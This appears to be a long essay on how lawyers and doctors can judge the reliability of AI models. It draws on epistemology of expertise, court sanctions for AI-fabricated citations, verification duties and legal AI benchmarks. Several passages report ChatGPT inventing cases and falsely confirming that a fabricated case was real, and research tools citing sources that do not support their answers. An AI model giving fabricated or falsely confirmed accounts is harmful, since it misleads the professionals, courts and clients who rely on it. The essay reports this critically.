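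Almotahari also doubts whether models understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, since they cannot use truth to govern what they assert. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested various models on what a character called Robin is free to say in different situations, and most treated her as free to assert only what she believes. This complicates Almotahari's doubt because it suggests that models represent part of the rule for honest assertion, although representing the rule does not make their own output follow it.

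The dispute affects what a professional needs before relying on a model more than whether they may rely on one. Almotahari concedes that an accurate model could pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does. He borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, from which we can infer things. A listener can often take an informant's word, but needs separate reason to think that an indicator works.

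### What can a professional find out about a model?

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence, all of which a professional can look for when deciding whether to trust a model.

| Evidence | What a professional can get for a model |
|---|---|
| The expert's arguments | Reasons on request, which the professional can judge only with some knowledge of the field |
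| Agreement from other experts | Answers from other models or colleagues, though often not independent ones |
| Appraisals and credentials | Test scores and published evaluations, but no licence |
| Interests and biases | The developer's commercial interests, but seldom their effect on a particular answer |
| Track record | A useful record, if somebody checks results on the same kind of task |

A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise but warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, which a well-coached witness also has. They don't help in judging a model's answers, because the wrong ones are also fast and polished.

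Lawyers and doctors have an advantage over Goldman's novice when they work in their own field. They can follow the argument and test a model on questions they have already answered, a method Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. An employment lawyer could try a model on ten disputes from past cases. The clinicians who use OpenEvidence outside their specialties are closer to the novice and may have to rely on other people's evaluations.

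Passing a professional examination is weaker evidence of general competence in a model than in a person. When a person passes a bar examination, we infer that they can do many things the examination did not cover. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that a model can perform impressively on one task and fail on a related one. Even if a model outscores physicians on a set of test cases, the score is good evidence only of how it will perform on cases of that kind.

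Commercial interest is easier to spot. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A hospital reading a vendor's own accuracy figures should allow for a similar bias.

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. He asked how people without expertise could judge a track record, and answered that they can later check some claims that they couldn't assess when the expert made them. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

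How long it takes to find out whether a model was right depends on the task. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and the course of a patient's illness may confirm a diagnosis within weeks. Nobody may ever find out whether advice to settle a lawsuit was good, because the case never went to trial. A model's track record can also suddenly stop being relevant when the developer replaces the model with a new version.

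### When does a second opinion add anything?

Agreement is the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to collect, since a user can ask a second model the same question in seconds. Its value as evidence depends on whether the second answer is independent of the first.

Suppose two advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If the second adviser instead repeats the first, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second opinion adds nothing.

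Goldman proves the point with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. If yes and no start out equally likely, a yes from the first adviser makes the odds 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. An independent second yes multiplies them by another 4, giving 16 to 1, which is the same 94%. For a second adviser who may have been influenced by the first, the multiplier is

P(second says yes | first says yes, and yes is correct) ÷ P(second says yes | first says yes, and yes is wrong).

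For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Someone who goes along with the first adviser only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the first adviser is right or wrong.

Cases between full copying and full independence are probably more common. If the second adviser copies the first half the time and otherwise makes an independent judgement that is right 80% of the time, both are right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 12%. When they agree, they are right about 86% of the time, which is closer to the 80% for full copying than to the 94% for full independence.

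A model asked to confirm its own answer is close to the blind follower, as when a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real. Two models from different companies are more independent, but their developers train them on much of the same public text. Goldman had already noted that two experts who never influence each other may have learned from the same third person. A law firm that wants to use one model to check another needs to know how often the second accepts the first one's wrong answers. Overall accuracy scores don't show how independent the two models are.

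The same reasoning applies to the person who signs. In Goldman's account, a second expert's agreement adds evidence if that expert reached the answer independently, or started from the first expert's reasons but could have rejected them. A lawyer who reads the cited decisions meets that standard, even when the model found them. If the lawyer would have signed the brief whether or not its argument was sound, the signature gives the judge no more reason to believe the argument than the model's output did.

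### Is a good track record enough?

A track record describes an average, while a professional has to decide about one client or patient. Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy is necessary but does not by itself justify relying on a particular output. They add three conditions:

- **Humility.** The system shows where its answer may fail and what the user should do about it.
- **Access.** The user can inspect the evidence for an answer and challenge it.
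- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system does not sideline what users and the people affected know, such as a patient's own account of a symptom.

The first two help a professional judge whether a particular answer is sound. The third is partly about fairness, though a system that discounts what patients report will also make mistakes. In this framework, Karnatak and colleagues propose what systems ought to provide, but they do not offer a tested way to measure it.

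Reliability can be enough to justify believing a model's answer. Marchal and colleagues favour the view that a system need not understand the truth as long as it tracks it, and doctors already act on blood counts that they could not reproduce. If a model had a long record on the same narrow task, and the conditions under which it fails were known, a doctor could reasonably believe its answer without reworking it. Insisting on reworking it would be the mistake that Hardwig warned against.

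But an American laboratory that runs blood counts also needs a federal certificate and a director who is responsible for the results. If the results start to drift, it is somebody's job to find out why, correct them and warn the doctors who relied on them. A language model can be accurate without anyone having that job. A developer or hospital could take it on by contract, and relying on the model would then be much more like relying on the laboratory.

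Even if an expert has good reason to believe a language model's conclusion, signing it also vouches for the inquiry or examination behind it. A doctor who knows that the software is right about clear lungs 95% of the time may have good reason to believe what it writes about today's patient. But if nobody listened to the patient's chest, the signed note reports an examination that did not happen.

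## What have courts and tribunals punished lawyers for?

Courts have punished lawyers since 2023 for filing briefs that cite decisions nobody has read. A federal judge in New York ruled on the first well-known case that year.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers only two years to sue. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers replied that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that time limit, and they cited a series of decisions. Steven Schwartz had done the research and writing, but he was not admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any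 of the cases.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel traced the decisions to requests that Schwartz, a lawyer, made to ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, then to "provide case law in support", and later to "show me more cases". At least six of the decisions it produced did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over a man's death and becomes a claim by a passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok.

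Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks after the filing that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation, and then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had already searched for *Varghese* without success, but neither lawyer told the judge. Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT only on May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. He claimed then that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, but at the hearing in June he conceded that his research had consisted of using ChatGPT. He had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had answered that it was. He first said that this had misled him, and later that it had confirmed his suspicions.

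Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to every real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Because he had raised sanctions without a motion from the other side, binding precedent required him to find bad faith, and poor research alone would not have been enough. He found bad faith in LoDuca's signing without any inquiry and in the false statements that followed. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

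### Lnu v. Blanche

Three years later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dealt with lawyers who had more warning and gave worse answers. Mike Singh Sethi, who appears to run an immigration firm in Orange, California, represented three asylum seekers and signed an opening brief that cited two non-existent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The brief also attributed quotations to two real decisions that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point out these errors.

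William Rounds, who was to argue the appeal, found the two non-existent cases while preparing and told Sethi. Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither supported the argument. At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI. Minutes later, under further questioning, he conceded that it was "possible". He then revealed that an unlicensed law graduate had written the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it.

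The judges ordered both men to explain why they should not face sanctions, suspension or disbarment. By then they had also found misdescribed cases in the reply brief, and five citations to non-existent cases in Sethi's briefs for two other appeals, including "Eduardo v. Garland" again. The lawyers answered that their firm banned AI and told its writers to check their citations. They admitted that they did not "normally vet citations" themselves and that AI was probably the source of the errors. They apologised and hired a licensed lawyer to read future drafts. But in one of the other appeals, Sethi again replaced fake cases with real ones and told the court only that the fake ones were "errors".

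In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 3, 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before the court for six months. The judges wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, no matter who or what drafted it, and stressed that they were not punishing the use of AI. The two lawyers had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at their firm must also state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether AI was used.

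Only Sethi had signed the briefs, so only he broke the rules that make a signer responsible for a brief's contents. Rounds received the same penalty for what he told the judges. They wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the motion to correct had disclosed the AI use and included an apology.

The judges inferred that both men had lied. They could not see how a typing error could turn *Udo v. Garland* into "Eduardo v. Garland", with a different volume and page, and concluded that the lawyers knew the errors were not typing errors. For the second pair, *Lai* and "Lay", the years also differed. A lawyer who trusted the firm's ban on AI might sincerely have looked for an innocent explanation, but only briefly. Rounds's denials at the hearing are harder to defend, because he could not have known that nobody had used AI, even if he was unaware of anyone using it.

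The clients won their appeal in November 2025, so they probably had no loss to sue over.

The fine was probably the least of Sethi's penalties. On July 1, the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that reviews immigration judges' decisions, also suspended him for six months. Writing for the board in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane (2026) explained that a suspension by a federal court normally leads to matching discipline there. Sethi argued that a duty to disclose or verify would protect the public and that his clients would suffer, and he disputed having knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit. The board found that he had not rebutted the presumption of matching discipline and dismissed the claims about his clients as speculative. The suspension also covers the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security, where immigration lawyers do much of their work.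 On October 1, the board made the decision a precedent.

### The heaviest penalties

Some lawyers have fared worse than Sethi and Rounds. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), the Sixth Circuit ruled against two Tennessee lawyers in a long dispute over a town's fireworks show. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which a federal judge in Oregon punished the lawyers on one side of a family dispute over a winery. The other three cases below involve professional discipline.

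| Case | Penalty | What was false | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whiting*, US appeals court, March 2026 | $15,000 fine for each of two lawyers, the opponents' legal fees, double costs | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact | Refusal to answer the court, earlier discipline |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon federal court, December 2025 to March 2026 | About $110,000 in all, and dismissal of the clients' claims | 15 fake cases and eight fake quotations | An attempted cover-up, no remorse |
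| Arleesha Wilson, Ohio, November 2026 | Indefinite suspension | Four fake cases | Admission only under questioning, neglect of other clients |
| Jisuh Lee, Ontario, July 2026 | Six-month suspension and $10,000 | Fake cases and arguments | Repeated lies about who had used ChatGPT |
| Abishek Kumar, England, reported September 2026 | Removal from the register of foreign lawyers | False citations in his own defence | Repetition after a warning, a criminal conviction |

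In the Oregon case, the judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500, following a tariff from the state's appeals court of $500 for a fake citation and $1,000 for a fake quotation. The opponents' costs and fees added $94,704.38, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), and a second lawyer must pay 15% of that amount. The lead lawyer therefore owes about $96,000 in total. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) combines the fine with the costs and fees and describes the total as a $110,000 fine, the highest yet.

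Much of the growth in penalties since *Mata* comes from orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which Avianca never requested in that case. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the lawyers who exposed their errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) attributes the largest sums to opponents who have learned to claim for the time they spend contesting a flawed filing. A large award may therefore reflect a long dispute over the errors or the opposing lawyers' high rates, as well as serious misconduct.

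Several of these penalties were severe partly because of other misconduct. Wilson owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including $625,000 from a malpractice suit by clients whose roofing dispute she had mishandled. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the penalty for her fake cases was $7,500. Kumar had also been convicted of knowingly employing a man who had no right to work in Britain, although the tribunal said either ground alone would have justified striking him off.

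LawNext's *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026) points out that the judges in *Whiting* never established that the lawyers had used AI. When the judges asked, the lawyers replied that the order was void and meant to harass them. One of the two, Van Irion, was already under a five-year suspension from a federal trial court for lying to it.

### Carelessness or lying?

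The Ontario case shows most clearly how much lying added to the punishment. Jisuh Lee, a lawyer for 30 years, was representing a client with little money for free when she filed a legal argument that ChatGPT had helped to write. The judge could not find several of the cases it cited. Lee blamed her staff, apologized and promised to take further training, and the judge accepted her apology. At that point, the consequences for her were some public embarrassment and six hours of courses.

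But she had no staff who could have done it, having employed no associate since 2020 and no law student since the previous summer. When an investigator from the Law Society of Ontario, which licenses the province's lawyers, asked who had written the document, she first refused to cooperate and later admitted that she had. Mach (2026), in *‘Out of character’*, reports that the disciplinary tribunal was "concerned" by her reckless reliance on the fake cases but "extremely troubled" by the lies. The tribunal imposed the six-month suspension that she and the law society had jointly proposed. She also faces contempt proceedings, which the judge referred to the province's attorney general after learning the truth.

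Two Oregon rulings a month apart suggest that how lawyers respond to their errors can affect how they are punished. In November 2025, a federal judge imposed no formal sanction on the firm Buchalter over two fake citations in a trademark case. According to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*, the associate who drafted the filing accepted sole responsibility, and the judge was satisfied with the firm's remedial steps. In *Couvrette*, decided by the same court in December, the lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled the argument without explaining why, which the judge called an attempted "cover-up", ABA Journal reported. The comparison is imperfect because his briefs contained 23 fakes and Buchalter's contained two.

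Kumar is an exception, and his case shows that carelessness can end a career if it continues after a clear warning. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which brought the case against him, never alleged dishonesty. It told him about the false citations in his written defence, and he admitted using AI. He then sent an email explaining himself, also drafted with AI, that contained more false citations. Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, quotes the tribunal's complaint of "repeated disregard for verifying submissions".

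The boundary between the two kinds of misconduct depends on what the lawyer knows and when. A lawyer who signs a brief tells the court that the cases in it exist. If they don't, the lawyer has made a false statement, usually without knowing it. The duty of candour forbids lawyers to mislead the court and requires them to correct a false statement once they know of it, so silence becomes deception when the lawyer learns the truth. Quietly replacing the fake case is not enough. The Ninth Circuit judges wrote that this leaves uncorrected the earlier claim that "this is a real case". They wanted the lawyer to say at once what was wrong and how it had happened.

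Courts have practical reasons to punish lying more heavily. Bush wrote that the judges could no longer rely on anything the two *Whiting* lawyers filed and had to check it all themselves. A lighter penalty for confession also gives a lawyer who discovers a mistake a reason to report it. But these rulings only cover lawyers whose explanations were not believed. If a court accepts a false story about a typing error, no ruling records the lie, so nobody knows how often such lies succeed.

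In practice, courts punish lawyers for failing to verify a model's output when that failure leaves a visible error, and they punish them more if they then conceal the error. Courts do not see the cases where a lawyer defers to a model and its citations happen to be sound.

### How common are these cases?

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches in Paris, began a database of decisions in which a court dealt with AI-generated falsehoods. It is the most widely used count of such cases. By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many involve people without a lawyer. Roughly two in five involve licensed lawyers, according to figures cited by Hicks that appear to come from the same database. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an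 AFP report, found that both lawyers and self-represented litigants had most often used chatbots.

Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks, and at that pace the whole quarter would reach about 200.

At least part of this decline may come from late reporting. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a total of only 712 on December 29, 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then, raising the count for those years by about a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would reach about 500, more than the present figure for the first quarter. The delay may be shorter now, as Charlotin was struggling to keep up in late 2025, when he was adding five or six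 cases a day, but it is too early to treat the most recent figures as complete.

Rulings also come months after the filings they concern. Castel ruled nearly four months after the first filing in *Mata*, and the Ninth Circuit ruled more than seven months after the hearing in *Lnu*. So the count for one quarter partly reflects how lawyers were using AI earlier that year or the year before.

Other counts show little sign of a decline, though each covers only one country. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 American federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September 3 in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and 100 by October 28 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). That is 24 more in eight weeks,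 though some of the rulings may be older.

All these counts leave out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge ignored or dealt with in an unpublished ruling. In his notes to the database, Charlotin says that it covers only fake citations in decisions about AI-generated content, though it includes some cases where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The counts probably miss misrepresented authorities most, because a quick search will show that the cited case exists, which makes the error easier to overlook.

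Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The United States alone has more than a million lawyers, and most of those in recent surveys use AI, so even several times the recorded number of cases would involve only a small fraction of them.

Judges see the problem differently because each case takes up their time. In Texas, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the opponent had supplied. She wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding such errors. A magistrate judge in New York complained that fake cases had forced him to research lawyers' misconduct when he should have been settling a routine procedural question. In *Whiting*, the court had to check every citation. These complaints are compatible with Charlotin's view, since a problem that is rare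 among lawyers can still take up a lot of a judge's time.

### Do the penalties deter anyone?

Bush set the *Whiting* fines at $15,000 each partly because he thought earlier, smaller ones had "plainly been inadequate", as the steady stream of new cases showed. In April 2025, the New York magistrate judge had put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. On one day in March 2026, two federal judges in Alabama ordered lawyers to pay more than $47,000 and $55,000 in fees. One judge also suspended the lawyer from the court for three months, and the other recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Canadian sums have grown too. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who called the $31,150 award the country's highest.

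Several lawyers have repeated the mistake after being caught. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more. The UIC Law Library describes two lawyers whose AI errors turned up in three federal courts. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* covers a California lawyer whom a federal judge removed from a Massachusetts case over false citations in three filings. These examples are limited evidence about whether penalties deter lawyers, because in some of them no court had imposed a penalty before the later errors. The *Whiting* lawyers are better evidence, because courts had already disciplined both of them for dishonesty and they still filed fake citations. But they also accused an appeals court of conspiring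 against them, so they may not be typical.

A penalty also cannot deter someone who does not know the risk. Jisuh Lee told the law society that she had not known about hallucinations until the judge confronted her in 2025, two years after *Mata* was publicized worldwide. Kumar said much the same in 2026, though the tribunal did not accept it. At Sethi's firm, the lawyers who would face the penalty were not the ones using AI, so the threat of a sanction could have worked only by making them read the cases their writers cited.

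About 90% of the decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of 2025 dated from that year, when penalties were already rising. But the number of lawyers using AI was growing too, and in Texas it doubled between 2024 and 2026. The number of fake citations could therefore have risen even if penalties made the average user more careful.

Charlotin attributes the apparent decline in cases in 2026 largely to better models and tools, and describes hallucination as "mostly a technical issue". Fear of sanctions would also produce a decline, but cases involving lawyers should then fall faster than those involving people who represent themselves, because only lawyers have a licence to lose. Better models would help both groups.

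The kinds of errors that remain would also help show whether fear of punishment or better tools had made the difference. Lawyers who read their cases out of fear would catch both fabricated and misrepresented authorities. Better models and automatic citation checks could remove most of the fabricated cases but leave many real ones that do not support the argument. The Ninth Circuit judges thought that misrepresented cases might prove more dangerous in the long run.

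## How much checking does a lawyer now owe?

Confirming that each cited case exists is not enough, because a brief can cite only real cases and still mislead the judge. Since 2023, courts in America and England have spelled out how much more a lawyer must check, mostly by applying duties that predate language models.

### Where the duty comes from

In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies a belief formed after a reasonable inquiry. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 mentioned how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. But in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the duty is personal, so the signer cannot delegate it to a trusted subordinate or a partner.

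The American Bar Association dealt with AI directly in Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion published in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants software to summarise a large set of contracts can first compare its summaries of a small sample with the contracts themselves. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not read every contract. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any misstatement of the law.

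An article in the National Law Review criticises the opinion for suggesting that a lawyer's past experience with a tool can justify less checking. It notes that the opinion also calls these tools "a rapidly moving target", so experience from last week may not predict how reliable a tool is today. Lawyers could answer much of this objection by repeating their tests after each update, if the vendor tells them about updates.

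England's High Court set out the duty in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who research the law with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court. The court's list of sources includes the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if they relied on a trainee's work. One error in the case shows why the original text matters. A barrister wrote that a section of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" councils to provide temporary housing while they review a homelessness decision, but the section says only that a council "may" do so.

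Florida has the most explicit rule so far. In May 2026, the state's Supreme Court amended its rules so that everyone who signs a court filing also represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). The rule took effect on June 15, covers people without a lawyer, and replaced local orders about disclosing AI use.

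Under Florida's older wording, signers vouch for a document's grounds only to the best of their knowledge, but the new statement has no such qualification. If it is read literally, a lawyer who checked carefully and still missed a fake case has made a false statement, although judges may choose not to sanction the lawyer. The phrase "accurately cited" is less clear. It could mean only that the name, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the point.

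Other states are considering similar rules. Connecticut's attorney rules committee proposed one in April, according to *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* (Sawicki, 2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California wants to write a duty to verify authorities into its rule on candour.

### Three levels of verification

A lawyer can verify three things about a source, each of which needs a different check: that it exists, that it says what the brief claims, and that it is still good law and supports the argument.

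| Level | Typical error | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | An invented case, or a real volume and page under the wrong name | A lookup in a database of court decisions |
| It says what the brief claims | A false quotation, a wrong page number, a misdescribed ruling | Somebody who reads the cited passage in context |
| It is still good law and supports the argument | A decision that a later court overturned, or one that doesn't fit the client's facts | A citator for the later history, a lawyer who knows the dispute for the rest |

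Even the first level of checking can miss errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a lawyer who looks up only the numbers will find a real case. Hicks adds that CourtListener's free lookup page checks only the first citation when someone pastes in a whole paragraph.

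Databases can also contain fake cases. When Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his ruling in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, imported its text with links to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that they removed the text within days.

For the second level, Liu and colleagues tested whether software could do the reading. They assembled 1,300 passages containing about 4,500 citations, roughly 1,100 of them false. Most of the passages came from appeal briefs filed before 2022, into which the researchers inserted errors. The best system they tested, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with searches of legal databases, found 95.2% of the altered quotations, 83.2% of the misdescribed rulings and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

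Across all types of error, the system found 84.4%, which is its recall, R. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of its warnings that were right), was only 55.0%. Precision follows from the other two figures:

P = (F1 × R) ÷ (2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

About six in ten warnings were therefore false alarms. That proportion would probably be higher in a real brief, where far fewer than a quarter of the citations are likely to be false. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. But some of the failures came from missing page numbers and from court decisions that the software could not open, and a better model would not fix those.

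Citators, which have tracked overturned decisions for decades, help with the third level, but the established ones require a paid subscription. Hicks writes that Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. In Harvey's tests, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator can't show whether a case fits the client's facts. A decision from another state might be real, correctly described and still in force, yet do little for the dismissed warehouse worker.

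### What does *Lnu* require?

The Ninth Circuit held in *Lnu v. Blanche* that whoever submits a brief must read every authority it cites, to make sure that each is real, correctly attributed and accurately described. The judges called it a "bare minimum" to ask whether a case is real and discusses the issue, and wrote that a competent lawyer must also "read and reason".

They did not mention a citator check, but California's rules separately require a lawyer's claims to rest on existing law or a good-faith argument for changing it. A lawyer who unknowingly relies on an overturned case risks breaking that rule. So in practice, lawyers have to check at all three levels, although the third leaves more room for honest disagreement about what a case supports.

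The judges also rejected several excuses. The lawyers argued that the false citations concerned minor points that nobody seriously disputed, but even a minor point needs real support. It didn't matter that other cases might have supported the same points, or that one of the misattributed quotations appeared in a different decision, because finding the right case was the lawyers' job. The judges accepted that an ordinary typing error would not necessarily break the rules.

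The standard is hardest to apply when deciding who must do the reading. The judges in *Lnu* endorsed a rule from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision by a California appeals court, that the responsible lawyer must have "personally read and verified" every citation. Taken literally, the rule would require a partner who signs a brief citing 30 cases to read all of them, even if a careful associate had already done so. The judges did not have to decide whether that was necessary, because no licensed lawyer had read the cases in *Lnu*.

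### The corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*

*Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery case from the same summer, comes closer to that problem because the signer had asked colleagues to check the citations. It also shows what can go wrong when a lawyer stops at the first level. Vice Chancellor Lori Will set out the facts on July 1.

Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed the plaintiffs' brief in a dispute over advance payment of legal fees. Five days after he filed it, the other side reported that it contained made-up citations, quotations and legal propositions. The next day Rollo admitted that he had used AI to revise the text and had failed to verify the citations, which he attributed to an oversight in a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, in which he removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements.

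For instance, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that the financial interests of fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always align with those of their companies. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such idea. Rollo had deleted the quotation marks, which turned fabricated quotations into misrepresented authorities. These are harder to catch, because a reader can search a decision for the exact words of a quotation but has to read the decision to find out that a paraphrase is wrong.

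Rollo told the court that the cases "are real" and supported his arguments. He also complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him first. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. Delaware's rule requires reasonable inquiry in the same words as federal Rule 11. Will wrote that a lawyer cannot satisfy it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

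In November the judge ordered Rollo to pay $2,500, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). By then it was known that a junior attorney had also worked on the citation check, and that Rollo had neither read the authorities nor rechecked the citations. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he almost certainly knew the risk. The ruling makes delegation a poor defence when the check fails, but it leaves open how much a partner should reread when an associate has checked well.

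### How often do legal research tools get the law wrong?

Lawyers would have less need to read every case if the tools seldom misdescribed one. The most quoted error rates come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh and colleagues tested AI research tools from Westlaw and Lexis in 2024. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its sources did not support it. Under a narrower definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucination. The percentages refer to answers, so they don't mean that up to a third of the citations in a brief would be false.

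These figures are now two years old. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit described them as the most recent independent data it knew of, but other researchers had tested newer products by then. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three products built for lawyers, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law, and compared them with lawyers from a US firm who worked without generative AI. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that all four products scored within four points of one another. In a press release on Business Wire, Alexi reported that its own answers were 80% accurate, against 71% for the lawyers.

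This result undercuts the English judges' view, expressed four months earlier, that freely available tools such as ChatGPT cannot do reliable legal research. But about one in five of Alexi's answers failed the accuracy test. The sample of products was also skewed. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Those results were probably poor, since a vendor would have had little reason to hide good ones.

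*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested how well AI tools compare statutes across states. One question was whether employers could make voluntary contributions to lower their unemployment insurance rates. The AI tool from Westlaw, a market leader, wrongly answered yes for 16 states. For Alabama and Florida, it cited real regulations that only explain how to appeal a rate, so a tool that only looks up whether citations exist would have passed them. For Virginia, it answered yes based on "general practice", even though it also stated that the statutes did not mention the deadline in question.

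In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tools might give a plausible answer but cite a real case that does not support it.

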